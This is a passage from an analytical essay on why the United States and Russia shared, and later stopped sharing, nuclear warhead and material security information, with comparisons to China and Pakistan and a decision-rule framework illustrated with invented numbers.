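- published information about warhead design, and criteria for deciding what should be published.

The third subject is unusual because the rivals shared an interest in keeping it secret from others. Each had reason to hide its designs from the other, but both would be worse off if a terrorist group could learn from published sources how to build a warhead.

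WSSX allowed the two countries to exchange only unclassified information, but unclassified information can still be sensitive. Olga Vorontsova of Arzamas-16 described three kinds of information: some that neither side could share under any conditions, some that only Russian and American specialists could share, and some that anyone in the world could have. WSSX mostly dealt with the second kind. For instance, a list of the ways an employee might get past a warhead store's alarms might be of little use to a nuclear power in a war but very useful to a thief.

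Under the agreement, the sender marked this kind of information as sensitive, and the recipient had to limit how many people saw it, use it only for the agreement's purposes and get permission before passing it to another country. These duties continued even if the agreement ended. Neither government could enforce them, since the agreement left disputes to consultation, but excluding classified information limited the harm a breach could do.

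A steering committee with members from both countries' energy and defence ministries had to approve the programme by consensus, so any of the four ministries could block a proposal. This probably slowed the work, but it gave the most cautious officials less reason to oppose the agreement as a whole.

The best-known success came at the dismantlement workshop in June 2000. Explosive sometimes sticks to other parts of an old warhead, and removing it can be dangerous. Specialists from Livermore, the third American weapons laboratory, explained how they dissolved it with the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide. The Russians announced that the United States "has given us a gift".

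This exchange was easier than many because the Americans did most of the disclosing. They described a method they used on their own weapons, and the Russians could try it in Russia without saying which warheads had the problem or how the explosive was arranged. A government can sometimes get help with a weakness just by listening to a rival talk about its own weaknesses.

### TOBOS and the limits of a direct answer

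Monitoring warheads was a more difficult subject. The main project on it was TOBOS, whose Russian name means roughly "technologies for ensuring the safety of dangerous systems". It aimed to track warheads in their containers and check their condition during storage and transport. Sandia had already developed a device for this, the T-1, so the simplest way to help would have been to ship T-1s to Russia.

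According to Ding, Russia would not install American electronic monitors. Its reluctance is understandable, because a device that sits next to a warhead and sends out data would be an excellent place to hide a transmitter. Russian officers could take a railcar apart to inspect it, but proving that every chip in a monitor was harmless would have been much harder. Even a device with nothing hidden in it would have been a risk if the Americans knew how to read or block its signals.

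The American engineers therefore supplied experience and testing to help Russia develop its own system, designed by VNIIA and other Russian organisations. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA told Hecker's roundtable that his institute tested a T-1 while Sandia tested the Russian equivalent. Both systems worked and did much the same job. The Russians had their design checked by people who had built something similar, and the Americans could learn little about Russian warhead stores from a T-1 tested in Moscow.

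The 12th GUMO then offered a Defence Ministry research centre in the north of St Petersburg as a test site for the Russian system. Engineers tested versions for storage sites, road vehicles and trains, which let the Americans learn how the system performed without visiting a working warhead store. Because WSSX excluded classified information, the project did not include warhead designs, and the Russians did not have to disclose where the stores were.

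The project seems to have been more successful than the attempt to protect buildings at Arzamas-16 that the Americans could not enter. The engineers at VNIIA understood their monitoring system because they had helped create it and had discussed it at length with people who knew its likely faults. But the praise for TOBOS comes mainly from people who worked on it. Sviridov said work to introduce some of the technologies continued at Defence Ministry facilities after the project ended, but he did not say how many sites received them or how well they worked.

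Ding also describes "negative guidance", a way of helping without giving direct answers. One side explains what it plans to do, and the other says only whether the plan is on the right track. Suppose a Russian engineer proposes a way of powering a sensor, and an American knows from classified work that it will fail. The American can advise him to think again without saying why or describing what the United States does instead. This could save the Russian months of wasted work.

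Each answer still reveals something. Suppose the Americans use one of eight plausible designs for a device. If the Russians can ask whether the American design is in a particular group, three well-chosen questions will identify it, because each answer halves the possibilities. If they can only ask about one design at a time, they may need seven. Anyone giving negative guidance therefore has to consider what all the answers reveal together, including those colleagues gave at earlier meetings.

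Refusing to answer can itself give away a secret. If an engineer comments freely on nine proposals and refuses to discuss the tenth, the other side can probably guess where the secret is. This is the unravelling problem again. The two sides can avoid it by agreeing in advance which subjects are closed, so that a refusal reveals nothing about a particular proposal. Ding's theory suggests that experience from earlier meetings would help them do this.

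Negative guidance also requires the side receiving help to reveal more than the side giving it, because the recipient has to describe its own plans. Those plans need to be worth describing. Vorontsova said early contacts had reassured her laboratory that neither country had a critical advantage in its designs. A country that was far behind would have fewer good ideas for the other side to confirm or reject, and might benefit only from a direct explanation.

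### Substitutes for letting people in

The teams protecting loose nuclear material needed to see rooms more than weapon designs, and the Energy Department looked for ways to prove what was in a room without entering it. Its January 2000 guidance let officials accept other evidence when a Russian site refused entry. According to GAO, the department specified that evidence in the contract and paid for work only after receiving it.

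Officials could combine four kinds of evidence, which differ a good deal in what they can prove.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs before and after the work | The room now has new doors, locks or cameras | Whether it is the right room, what the containers hold and whether the equipment works |
| Videotape | An alarm or lock works in a demonstration | Whether staff use it when nobody is filming |
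| A visit by one specialist | The equipment is in the right building and works that day | Anything outside that person's expertise, and what happens afterwards |
| A director's signed certificate | A named person takes responsibility for the claim | Whether the claim is true |

The substitutes are better evidence that a contractor has done the work than that the work was worth doing. A sealed container of plutonium can look much like a container of something harmless. A visitor could tell the difference with a measuring instrument if the site allowed the instrument in. Otherwise, the department would have to take Russia's word for what was inside.

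A certificate is especially weak evidence on its own, because the director could release the department's money by signing it. A visit would make it more reliable, because a director who expected an American to check even a few of his claims would take a bigger risk by lying about any of them.

The substitutes did not necessarily solve Russia's problem either. A site with something to hide might reasonably prefer a visitor, who remembers only some of what he sees, to a photograph that intelligence analysts can study for years. Whatever the reason, the department was still testing the approach at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 in February 2001, and after a year it had reached no agreements under the new guidance.

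### China

China is a useful test of Ding's theory because its weapons scientists also asked the United States for help with warhead safety. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces their contacts with Los Alamos to 1978, when the physicist Yang Fujia visited with a Chinese delegation. In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, to become the first Westerner to visit China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Agnew walked through the tunnels and brought back rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse, along with a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. The Energy Department refused the request, saying that the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

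The visits continued in 1990, when five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Hecker says the Chinese knew that three of them had connections with American intelligence analysis but gave the group extraordinary access anyway.

Hecker first visited China in March 1994. He wanted to know whether it had the same problems with nuclear material as Russia, and at one civilian institute he found security lax or non-existent. He and his colleagues also concluded that China had designed its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on strict procedures to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design feature that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive goes off at a single point, such as where a bullet hits it. When Hecker returned in October, his hosts were particularly interested in cooperating on safety and security features built into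 the weapon.

This kind of weakness is hard to fix from outside, and the visit also gave Washington a reason for caution. The Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their warheads safer. China carried out one test that same week without telling its guests. According to a recent book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, that test demonstrated principles for a more advanced generation of warheads and helped China move towards putting several on one missile. A test in July 1996 did involve an explosive that is less likely to go off by accident. China was making its arsenal safer and more powerful at the same time, so an American who helped with safety might have found it difficult to avoid making the weapons more powerful too.

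Yang advised Hecker to come as a scientist and keep official business separate, because China's weapons laboratory could approve scientific visits itself. But the State Department limited the first exchanges to nonproliferation and safeguards, and officials from six agencies supervised them. The Energy Department brought in more of its laboratories, China brought in civilian institutes, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had formed with Chinese weapons scientists. The programme still held five major workshops in two years. In June 1998, at an institute in Beijing, it demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material.

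The exchanges ended soon afterwards. In January 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox completed a classified report concluding that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced warheads. In March *The New York Times* reported on a suspected breach at Los Alamos, and the government fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards, but by then the exchanges had ended.

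In Ding's theory, the United States withheld complex safety technology from China because the two countries' scientists lacked the relationships needed to share it. They did have less contact than American and Russian scientists, and a few delegations a year could not teach them as much about each other's limits as symposia with more than a hundred participants. But Hecker's account suggests that they had so little contact largely because Washington restricted it. The Energy Department also refused the request for warhead locks before anyone had found out whether engineers could discuss them safely.

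American and Chinese specialists did find other subjects to work on. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that ran from 2014 to 2020 and dealt partly with nuclear and radiological terrorism. The two governments also jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Unofficial experts met there in July 2026, but strategic competition had derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

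### Pakistan

Pakistan accepted about $100 million of basic American help with nuclear security, but Ding reports that it feared complex devices might contain spying equipment or a hidden "kill switch" that would let the United States disable its weapons. Unlike a fence, an electronic lock inside a warhead might let the country that paid for it disable the weapon if the two countries became enemies, and the owner could discover the fault only when trying to use the weapon.

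A kill switch would make X in the decision rule enormous, because Pakistan relies on its nuclear weapons to deter a much larger neighbour. Even a small chance of sabotage could outweigh the benefit of a better lock. Russia had a similar fear about American monitors, but its institutes could build their own and its engineers already knew their American counterparts, so it could accept advice and refuse the hardware. This would have been harder for Pakistan to arrange, because it had no comparable history of joint work with American weapons scientists.

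The result fits Ding's theory well, though the law may also explain it. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states but not Pakistan. The treaty forbids members to help unrecognised states make nuclear weapons. American lawyers could therefore object more strongly to helping with the inside of a Pakistani warhead than a Russian or Chinese one, however well the engineers knew each other.

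### Do political relations explain it all?

Perhaps governments simply share more with countries they get on with. American relations with Russia were unusually good when the warhead work began, while Washington suspected China of spying and Pakistan suspected Washington of planning sabotage. Ilkaev gave Russia's and America's top leaders some of the credit for the fast start, because their approval of specific projects had avoided most of the bureaucratic difficulties.

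Ding's theory more readily explains why the same two countries could share some technologies but not others. Pakistan accepted basic help from the United States but feared its complex devices. Russia accepted armoured blankets in 1992 but tested warhead monitors with the Americans only after years of joint work. But the political explanation can also account for this if governments want better relations before they take larger risks.

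Cases where governments were friendly but their scientists did not know each other, or the reverse, are more informative. American and Chinese weapons scientists wanted to do more together, but Washington stopped them, which favours the political explanation. The Joint Verification Experiment also favours it. According to Avrorin, the American and Soviet weapons laboratories had no direct contact before they began to cooperate, yet their governments agreed to let foreign teams measure nuclear explosions. Political leaders made that first contact possible, although measuring an explosion differs from teaching a rival to build a safety device.

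The later years of WSSX give Ding more support. Most of the work on TOBOS, one of the engineers' most sensitive projects, took place between 2000 and 2005, even though both the money and the list of permitted subjects were shrinking by late 2002. Vorontsova thought the programme had shown that such cooperation was possible "in the absence of political friendship". She and the other participants had good reason to value their relationships highly, and they may have underestimated how much their governments were still protecting them.

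Most plausibly, political leaders decided whether the scientists could meet, and the scientists' experience with each other then affected how much they could usefully say. If so, a government that waits for an emergency before allowing contact will have to build trust just when it needs that trust most. But good working relationships cannot replace political permission. WSSX lapsed, in 2005 by Hecker's account and in 2007 by Ding's, even though specialists on both sides had tried to extend it.

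## Why Russia's openness shrank

Russia's openness shrank unevenly. Restrictions tightened in 1999, eased at the warhead sites from 2003, and tightened again from 2013 until very little joint work was left. While the warhead safety agreement was running out in the mid-2000s, the 12th GUMO let American teams into storage sites that it had kept closed to them throughout the 1990s. A good explanation has to account for the easing as well as the tightening.

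### The break of 1999

Early in 1999 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, began to obstruct American visits more often. *Renewing the Partnership* (Bukharin, Bunn and Luongo, 2000) reports that permission to enter the closed cities became harder to get and that some joint work on monitoring warhead dismantlement stalled. Participants from both countries blamed several things, including NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and American restrictions on visits to US laboratories, which followed the Chinese espionage scandal that also ended American exchanges with China.

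That September the Energy Department made matters worse. American specialists could not enter the most secret buildings at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, so the two countries' laboratories had agreed that Russian experts would assess the weak points and design the improvements. The Americans would pay for the equipment, and the Russians would install it and send back written assurances, reports, photographs and videotapes.

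Agreement on the four plants that assemble and dismantle warheads took longer. The FSB halted talks in autumn 1995. Two years later, Russian weapons scientists persuaded the FSB to allow a first project, and in the winter of 1997–98 the Energy Department and Minatom signed a similar agreement for the plants.

By 1999, officials at the department's headquarters no longer thought these arrangements were good enough. Newspapers were running many stories about corruption in Russia and stolen aid, and the officials feared that one proven misuse of funds could end the programme. At a few other sites, Russian staff seemed to have misled the Americans about what a building contained. When the department's inspector general reported that access was critical, the programme's managers told Russia to allow more or lose its contracts. Russia did not, so the department stopped new contracts at all six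 sites and at the Elektrostal fuel plant, where Russia had repeatedly broken promises of better access.

Bukharin and colleagues call the decision on the six sites bad faith because Russian negotiators had said from the start that they had no legal power to give what the department was now demanding. The department did have grounds for complaint, since it could not confirm that Chelyabinsk-70 had installed everything the department had paid for. But the FSB already suspected that the Americans were there to collect intelligence and, according to Russian participants, took the broken agreements as confirmation.

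In spring 2000 Russia proposed that the FSB supervise all movements of the programme's American staff, even at civilian sites where there had rarely been trouble. It seems to have dropped the idea, and by May the two sides had agreed on limited access to some additional areas of the two laboratories. Work at the warhead plants did not resume. The department had meanwhile said it would consider photographs and certificates again, but it had shown that it might withdraw from a signed arrangement.

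While a new access agreement was still a draft, the Energy Department told GAO that it would let the department expand its work, though some sensitive areas might stay closed. The department and Minatom signed the agreement in September 2001. In July 2002, Minatom cited its terms when refusing to let GAO staff into two sites. By early 2003, according to GAO, the agreement had not given the department access to any of the sites where work had yet to start.

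### How the warhead sites opened

The Pentagon eventually did better with the 12th GUMO. General Igor Valynkin took over the directorate in August 1997, when some Russian military leaders were already asking whether they still needed American help. For his first year, he refused even to take a phone call from an American. Bill Moon, who managed the Pentagon's side of the work, describes this in the Stimson Center's *2000 Russian Ministry of Defense Visit to Francis E. Warren Air Force Base* (2020).

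Valynkin spent part of that year touring about 40 of his storage sites. His officers told the Americans that he fired 17 of the commanders afterward. He wanted better security, but his troops were installing the American fencing slowly and struggled to do it precisely enough for the sensors to work. The Pentagon offered to pay contractors to install it if American officials could see the work.

*The Story Behind U.S. Access to Russian Nuclear Warhead Storage Sites* (Moon 2021) describes the five years of talks that followed. Over those years, a total of 40 to 50 team members made 250 trips to Russia and held more than 125 conference calls. The Russian government had to approve a special telephone line for the calls because 12th GUMO officers could not use international lines.

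Russia suggested cameras operated by its own staff, overhead photographs, or checks by Russian contractors. The Americans replied that none of these met the rules for contracts worth more than $10 million a site. They would negotiate the number of visitors and the length of visits, but at least one American had to be present. The Energy Department made much the same demand in September 1999, but the Pentagon had made it from the beginning, so no Russian officer could accuse the Pentagon of breaking an agreement.

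The Russians also had a way to check whether the Americans meant what they said. Moon's team was warned before every trip that Russian security services were probably listening to their hotel rooms, and they kept to the same position in private. Any listeners would have known that the Americans expected to be overheard, so these conversations were imperfect evidence. Still, dozens of people would have struggled to keep up a false story over 250 trips.

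In the summer of 2000, Valynkin visited an air force base in Wyoming. His hosts had permission to show him a nuclear storage bunker but not to take him inside. He pointed out that General Habiger had entered a Russian one, and after a tense half-hour and some calls to Washington, they let him in. Over the next year and a half, Valynkin argued for American access with President Vladimir Putin. Moon doubts that he would have risked his reputation this way if the Americans had kept him out of the bunker.

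Reciprocity had worked before. In 1994, when Russia was still keeping Americans away from all its plutonium, the Energy Department showed Russian experts how it guarded plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. Russia then agreed to cooperate on 30 tonnes of civilian plutonium at Mayak.

On 1 April 2002, Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov decided to admit American specialists to four warhead storage sites, and later added two more. Smith attributes the decision to economics. Russia wanted Western investment and markets, and Kasyanov, a former finance minister, could gain American goodwill for trade talks while giving up little. Smith offers no direct evidence of what Kasyanov was thinking, and Moon gives more credit to Valynkin. The attacks of 11 September 2001 may also have helped, since they made nuclear terrorism harder to dismiss. These accounts are compatible, because Valynkin could have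 argued for access and Kasyanov could have agreed because it required few concessions.

The two sides signed an access agreement in February 2003. (Moon's 2021 account dates the news of Putin's consent to July 2003, but his earlier one gives April 2002, which fits the other evidence better.) The Americans could visit each site three times: before the work, partway through so they could make an interim payment, and at the end. They could see the security control centre, the guard posts and the inner fences around the bunkers. Kasyanov had granted roughly the access that American payment rules required and no more, but by 2012 the programme had worked at dozens of storage sites.

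Presidents Bush and Putin gave the work a further push at their February 2005 meeting in Bratislava. Their joint statement, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2005), set up a group under the American energy secretary and the head of Rosatom, which had to report on progress by 1 July and regularly afterwards. The Kremlin's website briefly carried a more detailed version, apparently by mistake. According to *Not so hidden progress* (2005), this version said that the Russian Defence Ministry would provide a list by July of the sites that needed work, and that visits could begin by December. It also promised improvements at the four warhead plants and completion of all the work by 2008.

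The blog post's guess is that the two governments still intended to do all this and had only removed it from the public text. They may instead have removed it because they had not agreed on it. If the guess is right, Russian leaders were willing to show the Americans more than they wanted the Russian public to know. Kasyanov had also made his decision quietly, and Smith thought the dullness of the subject had helped him overrule the bureaucracy.

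### Why a site commander would resist

Opening a warhead storage site to foreigners could help Russia but harm the officer who ran it. The site commander Smith describes thinks he needs only proper support from his superiors. Instead, they send him foreign experts, whom Smith compares to tax inspectors, and he fears for his career.

Valynkin's tour suggests that this fear was reasonable. If the story about the 17 dismissals is true, a commander whose site received a serious inspection had about a four in ten chance of losing his job. Before the tour, 12th GUMO officers had complained that headquarters could not afford to send its staff to the sites and that nobody senior had made a thorough visit for years. Moscow did not know how bad some of the sites were and might find out from American visitors. A commander could therefore want to keep Americans out even if he did not fear what the United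 States would do with the information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American help would cut the chance of a theft during a commander's posting from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and that a theft would certainly end his career. The help would then lower his risk of dismissal by half a percentage point. But if the Americans' visit had a 5 per cent chance of exposing a fault that got him fired, it would raise that risk by ten times as much. The state weighs the theft much more heavily, because a stolen warhead could do it far more harm than the loss of one officer.

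The 12th GUMO also relied on these commanders for advice on whether to grant access. Smith thought the most favorable recommendation it could expect from them was "conditioned acceptance". Even honest officers would probably report more about the secrets at risk than about the weaknesses in security, because they stood to lose from the visits. Leaders who relied on those reports would overestimate X, the damage from exploitation, and underestimate how much help could achieve.

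Valynkin had the opposite incentive. Once he had fired the commanders, he was responsible for fixing their sites, and the Americans were offering to pay for it. A government can also reduce the commanders' fear directly. Bukharin and colleagues proposed an "amnesty" at sites with uranium and plutonium, during which staff would not be punished if their stock counts didn't match the old records.

Supporters of openness took risks too. The Russian experts who negotiated the access arrangements of the 1990s had lobbied their own security officials to accept the terms, and the US Energy Department's reversal in 1999 damaged the experts' credibility. Bukharin and colleagues doubted that these experts would ever argue for the programme as energetically again.

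### How the cooperation ended

In October 2012 Russia said that it would not renew the umbrella agreement on its existing terms when it expired the following June. The Foreign Ministry wanted "a more modern legal framework" and said that the American proposal did not fit Russia's ideas about cooperation (RIA Novosti, 2012). *Nuclear Disarmament Program's End Draws Near* (von Twickel, 2012) reports a more direct explanation from Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov, who said that Russia's "financial capabilities are now substantially bigger" and that it wanted to work with the United States as an equal. He added that the programme had done most of its work and that Russia had already considered leaving in 2006, when the agreement last came up for renewal.

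An unnamed Russian diplomat called the agreement "discriminatory", according to TASS, which also reported concern that the United States was learning too much about Russia's arsenal. Guarino (2014) writes in *U.S. Nuclear Security Efforts in Russia Stalled Amid Ongoing Ukraine Crisis* that Moscow let the agreement expire partly because of the waiver of Russian accident claims.

The Defence Ministry, which received much of the aid, was less eager to stop. One of its officials told the newspaper *Kommersant* that the ministry would have to find money that was not in the state arms programme. Senator Lugar, who had been in Moscow that August, thought officials there wanted to amend the agreement rather than end it.

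In June 2013 the United States and Russia signed a narrower replacement for the Nunn-Lugar agreement, a protocol to an existing multilateral agreement on nuclear clean-up in Russia. According to the U.S. State Department's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation* (2013), the protocol covered the security of nuclear material, customs checks, the conversion of research reactors to safer fuel and the dismantling of submarines. Russia would finish destroying its missiles and chemical weapons without American help and would take full responsibility for protecting its warheads. American work with the Defence Ministry ended, and the United States lost the access to warhead sites that had taken so long to negotiate.

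The Energy Department's remaining work soon slowed. On 4 March 2014, two weeks before Russia annexed Crimea, a senior official said it had stalled since the old agreement expired. The dispute over Ukraine then led to a break in cooperation. Interfax's *Russia's Rosatom ready to continue nuclear safety cooperation with US* (2015) includes a statement from Rosatom that Washington had suspended a joint working group on nuclear energy and security in March 2014 and, in May, had stopped planning new exchanges between laboratories.

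Washington had hoped to punish Russia by cutting cooperation on nuclear energy and science but continuing it on nuclear security. In The World's *Relations with Russia chill, and nuclear security cooperation gets put on ice*, Matthew Bunn of Harvard summarised Russia's answer as "let's stop". On 16 December 2014, Russian officials meeting Americans in Moscow refused further help protecting Russia's largest stocks of weapons-usable material. The two sides recorded this in a three-page agreement, according to a *Boston Globe* report reprinted in part in the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Alliance* (2015).

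The same month, Congress withheld the $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested for nuclear security work in Russia, Arms Control Today (2015) reported. A separate defence law barred further CTR work there after the 2015 budget year unless Congress passed a new law allowing it, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics*. Russia ended the cooperation first in practice, but it might not have received further U.S. money anyway.

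The Energy Department had to leave work unfinished at eight Rosatom sites. In the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, Bunn lists some smaller projects that survived. The two countries continued to bring Russian-made uranium back from other countries, American experts still advised Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, and work went on at a few sites outside Rosatom and the Defence Ministry, including the Kurchatov Institute.

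In October 2016 Russia suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research and terminated another on converting research reactors. It said the reactor work was largely complete and that the United States had suspended cooperation in April 2014. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States and ends reactor conversion work*, these decisions mostly made official what had happened two years earlier. Russia suspended the research agreement rather than terminating it so that the work could resume if relations improved.

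Relations between Russia and the United States got much worse. By 2020, American staff could no longer visit Russian sites, and little specific information was available about security there, according to a GAO review that HSToday summarised. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made renewed cooperation even less likely. As of late 2026, there is no public sign that American specialists have returned. The two governments could have small technical contacts that they haven't disclosed, but a large programme of site visits would be hard to hide.

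### Which explanations fit the dates

Ryabkov gave recovered wealth as the reason, and it fits 2012 well. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, also connects the decision to Russia's "years of plenty" in *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (2015). But the restrictions of early 1999 came only months after a financial crisis, and the warhead sites opened while Russia was getting richer. In December 2014, Russia refused the remaining aid in the middle of a currency crisis. Money made it easier for Russia to refuse help, but it does not explain the timing of its refusals.

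The influence of the security services explains more of what happened in 1999. They had been suspicious from the beginning, and by the end of the decade they had more power to act on their suspicion. But their influence doesn't fully explain Russia's decisions about access. Putin had run the FSB during the clampdown of early 1999, yet as president he approved American visits to the warhead sites. He was popular enough to overrule the FSB when he saw a reason to, but in 2012 he apparently no longer saw a reason.

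Russian officers disliked being aid recipients long before 2012. On his visit to Wyoming in 2000, Valynkin refused the Americans' daily allowance and forbade his delegation to take it, although the other officers later arranged to collect theirs. By 2012 this resentment had more political support. The American aid agency USAID had to close its operations in Russia on 1 October, nine days before the Foreign Ministry's statement, and the ministry also told the UN children's agency to end its programmes. Ryabkov denied that either decision was connected with Nunn-Lugar, but the ministry had given much the same reason for both, that Russia should now be a donor.

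Legal objections do not explain well why Russia's openness shrank when it did. For years, 12th GUMO officials said that Russian law barred foreigners from warhead stores. Smith reports that American lawyers who studied the question thought this claim was defensible, but that the 1992 umbrella agreement might also provide a legal basis for access. The obstacle disappeared once Kasyanov made his decision. The liability terms had been in the umbrella agreement from the start, and Russia had extended it twice. After Bratislava, Sam Nunn was still complaining about liability and access disputes in a statement that NTI published. These disputes delayed projects throughout, and they gave Russia a respectable reason to leave once it wanted to.

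Quarrels over NATO and American foreign policy had inconsistent effects on Russia's openness. Restrictions followed the bombing of Yugoslavia but not the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russia signed the warhead access agreement in February 2003, and the sites stayed open after the United States invaded Iraq over Russian objections a month later. The work also continued after Russia's war with Georgia in 2008. The war in Ukraine was more damaging and best explains why Russia abandoned even the narrower replacement, but it came too late to explain the refusal of 2012 or the end of the warhead work in 2013.

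American behaviour explains some of the timing that these Russian motives don't explain. Access widened after the United States showed Russians its own plutonium in 1994 and a warhead bunker in 2000. It narrowed after Washington restricted Russian visits and broke its access agreements in 1999, and again after Washington suspended nuclear science cooperation in 2014, which Russia had valued. With so few cases, this pattern could partly be coincidence, or could partly reflect the state of relations, since governments that are getting on well are more likely to exchange visits.

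### How the decision changed

The table describes these events in the terms of the decision rule. Its entries are judgements about how things probably looked from Moscow, since nobody measured this.

| Term | 1999 | 2002–03 | 2012–13 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of help, (p₀ − p₁)L | High | High, and clearer after Valynkin's tour | Lower, with most improvements finished | Lower |
| Other aid, A | Valuable after the financial crisis | Goodwill for economic talks | Small beside state income | Smaller after American cuts |
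| Chance the rival already knows, q | Moderate | Rising | High for sites already visited | High |
| Chance of exploitation, e | Rising | Falling | Unclear | Rising |
| Damage from exploitation, X | High at weapons plants | Limited by the rules for visits | Much the same | Much the same |
| Loss of standing, R | Moderate | Low, because there was little publicity | High | Very high |

In August 2001, according to Moon, a Russian television programme reported that a detailed map of all the country's nuclear sites had appeared on a public American website the previous autumn. After that, a visit to a warhead store gave away less, because its location was no longer much of a secret. By 2012 American teams had also seen the guard posts and inner fences at many sites. This should have made it less risky for Russia to continue, so the reasons for stopping must lie in terms of the rule other than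 q.

The most likely reasons are that further help was worth less and that accepting it had become more embarrassing. Help was worth less partly because earlier work had succeeded, since a second fence adds less security than the first. Bunn thought embarrassment was decisive in 2014, when Russian leaders could no longer admit to needing American help during a confrontation with the West. In the Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation*, he took Rosatom's talk of "equality" as a hint that Russia might return to a programme that also included nuclear energy and science. Such a programme would raise the value of the help (A) and make accepting it less embarrassing (R).

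None of these changes had to be large. In the first worked case for the decision rule, disclosure had a net gain of only 3. That gain would disappear if the value of help fell from 6 to 3, or if the loss of standing rose from 3 to 6. It would also disappear if the value of help fell by just a quarter and the loss of standing rose by half. A government could therefore stop disclosing without any new fear of espionage, and even while some of its weaknesses remained.

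## What each side gained and lost

Disclosure probably benefited both Russia and the United States. Russia received billions of dollars' worth of help and ended up with safer nuclear sites, and there is no public sign that the United States used what it learned to attack or sabotage Russian weapons. The United States spent a great deal, some of it badly, to reduce a danger that both countries faced. The most commonly cited fact, that no Soviet warhead is known to have gone missing, is weak evidence that either country benefited.

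### What the work secured

The Pentagon measured the programme's success mainly by the weapons it helped to destroy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) reproduces the final scorecard, which runs to May 2013, just before the umbrella agreement expired. By then the programme had deactivated 7,616 warheads (the 2018 target was 9,265) and destroyed 926 long-range land-based missiles (target 1,288) and 33 missile submarines (target 40). It had also improved security at all 24 warhead storage sites in its plan.

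Most of these totals are poor measures of how securely weapons and nuclear material were kept. A deactivated warhead is out of service but may still exist, and scrapping an old missile does not make a poorly guarded uranium store more secure. By early 2002, the Pentagon had spent $1.27 billion on destroying weapons and $649 million on transporting, storing and guarding them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*.

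The Energy Department worked more directly on loose material. GAO reported in 2003 that the department had helped to protect about 228 tonnes, or 38 per cent of Russia's total, by January of that year. In 2010 GAO found considerable progress at warhead and material sites.

GAO reviewed the nuclear material security work again in February 2020. The Energy Department had spent more than $1 billion on it and had finished many of its planned projects at 25 sites, but its records were too incomplete for GAO to calculate what share. The American team put the share at 90 per cent at one site and lower at others. At one site, several kilometres of new fence, with guard towers and sensors, were only partly installed. At another, Russia ended the cooperation before signing contracts for new alarm software and a $1 million project to move the guards closer to what they were protecting.

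The department also rated each site's ability to keep its new systems working, based on factors such as training, maintenance and testing. Between GAO's 2010 report and the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half, though many sites still had some low scores. In their final reports, the American teams often worried about how well guards would respond to an alarm and whether Russia would pay for upkeep.

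Little is known about what has happened at these sites since. Few Americans have visited them, and Russia refused GAO's request to interview its officials. Six experts outside government told GAO that Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders but were doing too little to prevent theft by employees. One noted that the security services had tightened their control of the closed cities, which might have reduced the risk of such theft for now. Tighter control would be a partial return to the Soviet method, which relied more on controlling people than on securing the material itself.

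On a scale where 100 is best, NTI (2020) gave Russia 90 for control and accounting and 100 for security during transport, but 64 for preventing insider theft, 50 for security culture and 0 for corruption.

GAO's 2020 review covered 25 sites. It excluded warheads, Defence Ministry sites, and major facilities in three closed cities that Russia had never let into the programme. The review is good evidence of progress where Russia gave access, but it cannot show how secure the whole Russian stockpile became.

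### Why the absence of lost warheads proves little

In December 1991, Dick Cheney warned that 250 warheads could get loose. Supporters of Nunn-Lugar point out that nobody has confirmed the loss of even one. Graham Allison, director of the Belfer Center, called this a "miracle of miracles" in statements the center published in early 2015. Blanton and Savranskaya give Nunn-Lugar much of the credit.

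Cheney's figure of 250 was 1 per cent of the arsenal, the share he supposed would be lost, though both treat it as a prediction. If he had supposed 0.1 per cent, the figure would have been 25. The gap between 250 and zero therefore doesn't measure what the programme achieved.

A clean record is also weak evidence if a loss was never very likely. Suppose, using the invented figures from the first worked case, that Russia had a 10 per cent chance of losing a warhead without American help and a 4 per cent chance with it. The chance of a clean record would then be 90 per cent without help and 96 per cent with it. Someone who initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the programme had this effect, and a 50 per cent chance that it had none, should raise the first figure only to about 52 per cent after seeing no losses. The clean record would be much stronger evidence if losses had been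 likely without help.

Russian guards may well have kept the warheads secure without American help. The tactical warheads included some of the smallest weapons in the arsenal, and by Maslin's account Russia had brought them all home before any American equipment arrived. But guards who managed in 1992 might not have managed later, after years of late pay.

Russia could also have lost a warhead and hidden the loss, but it would have had to keep the secret for three decades without any thief, buyer or defector producing proof. A hidden loss of uranium is much easier to believe, because for years Russia barely kept an inventory of it.

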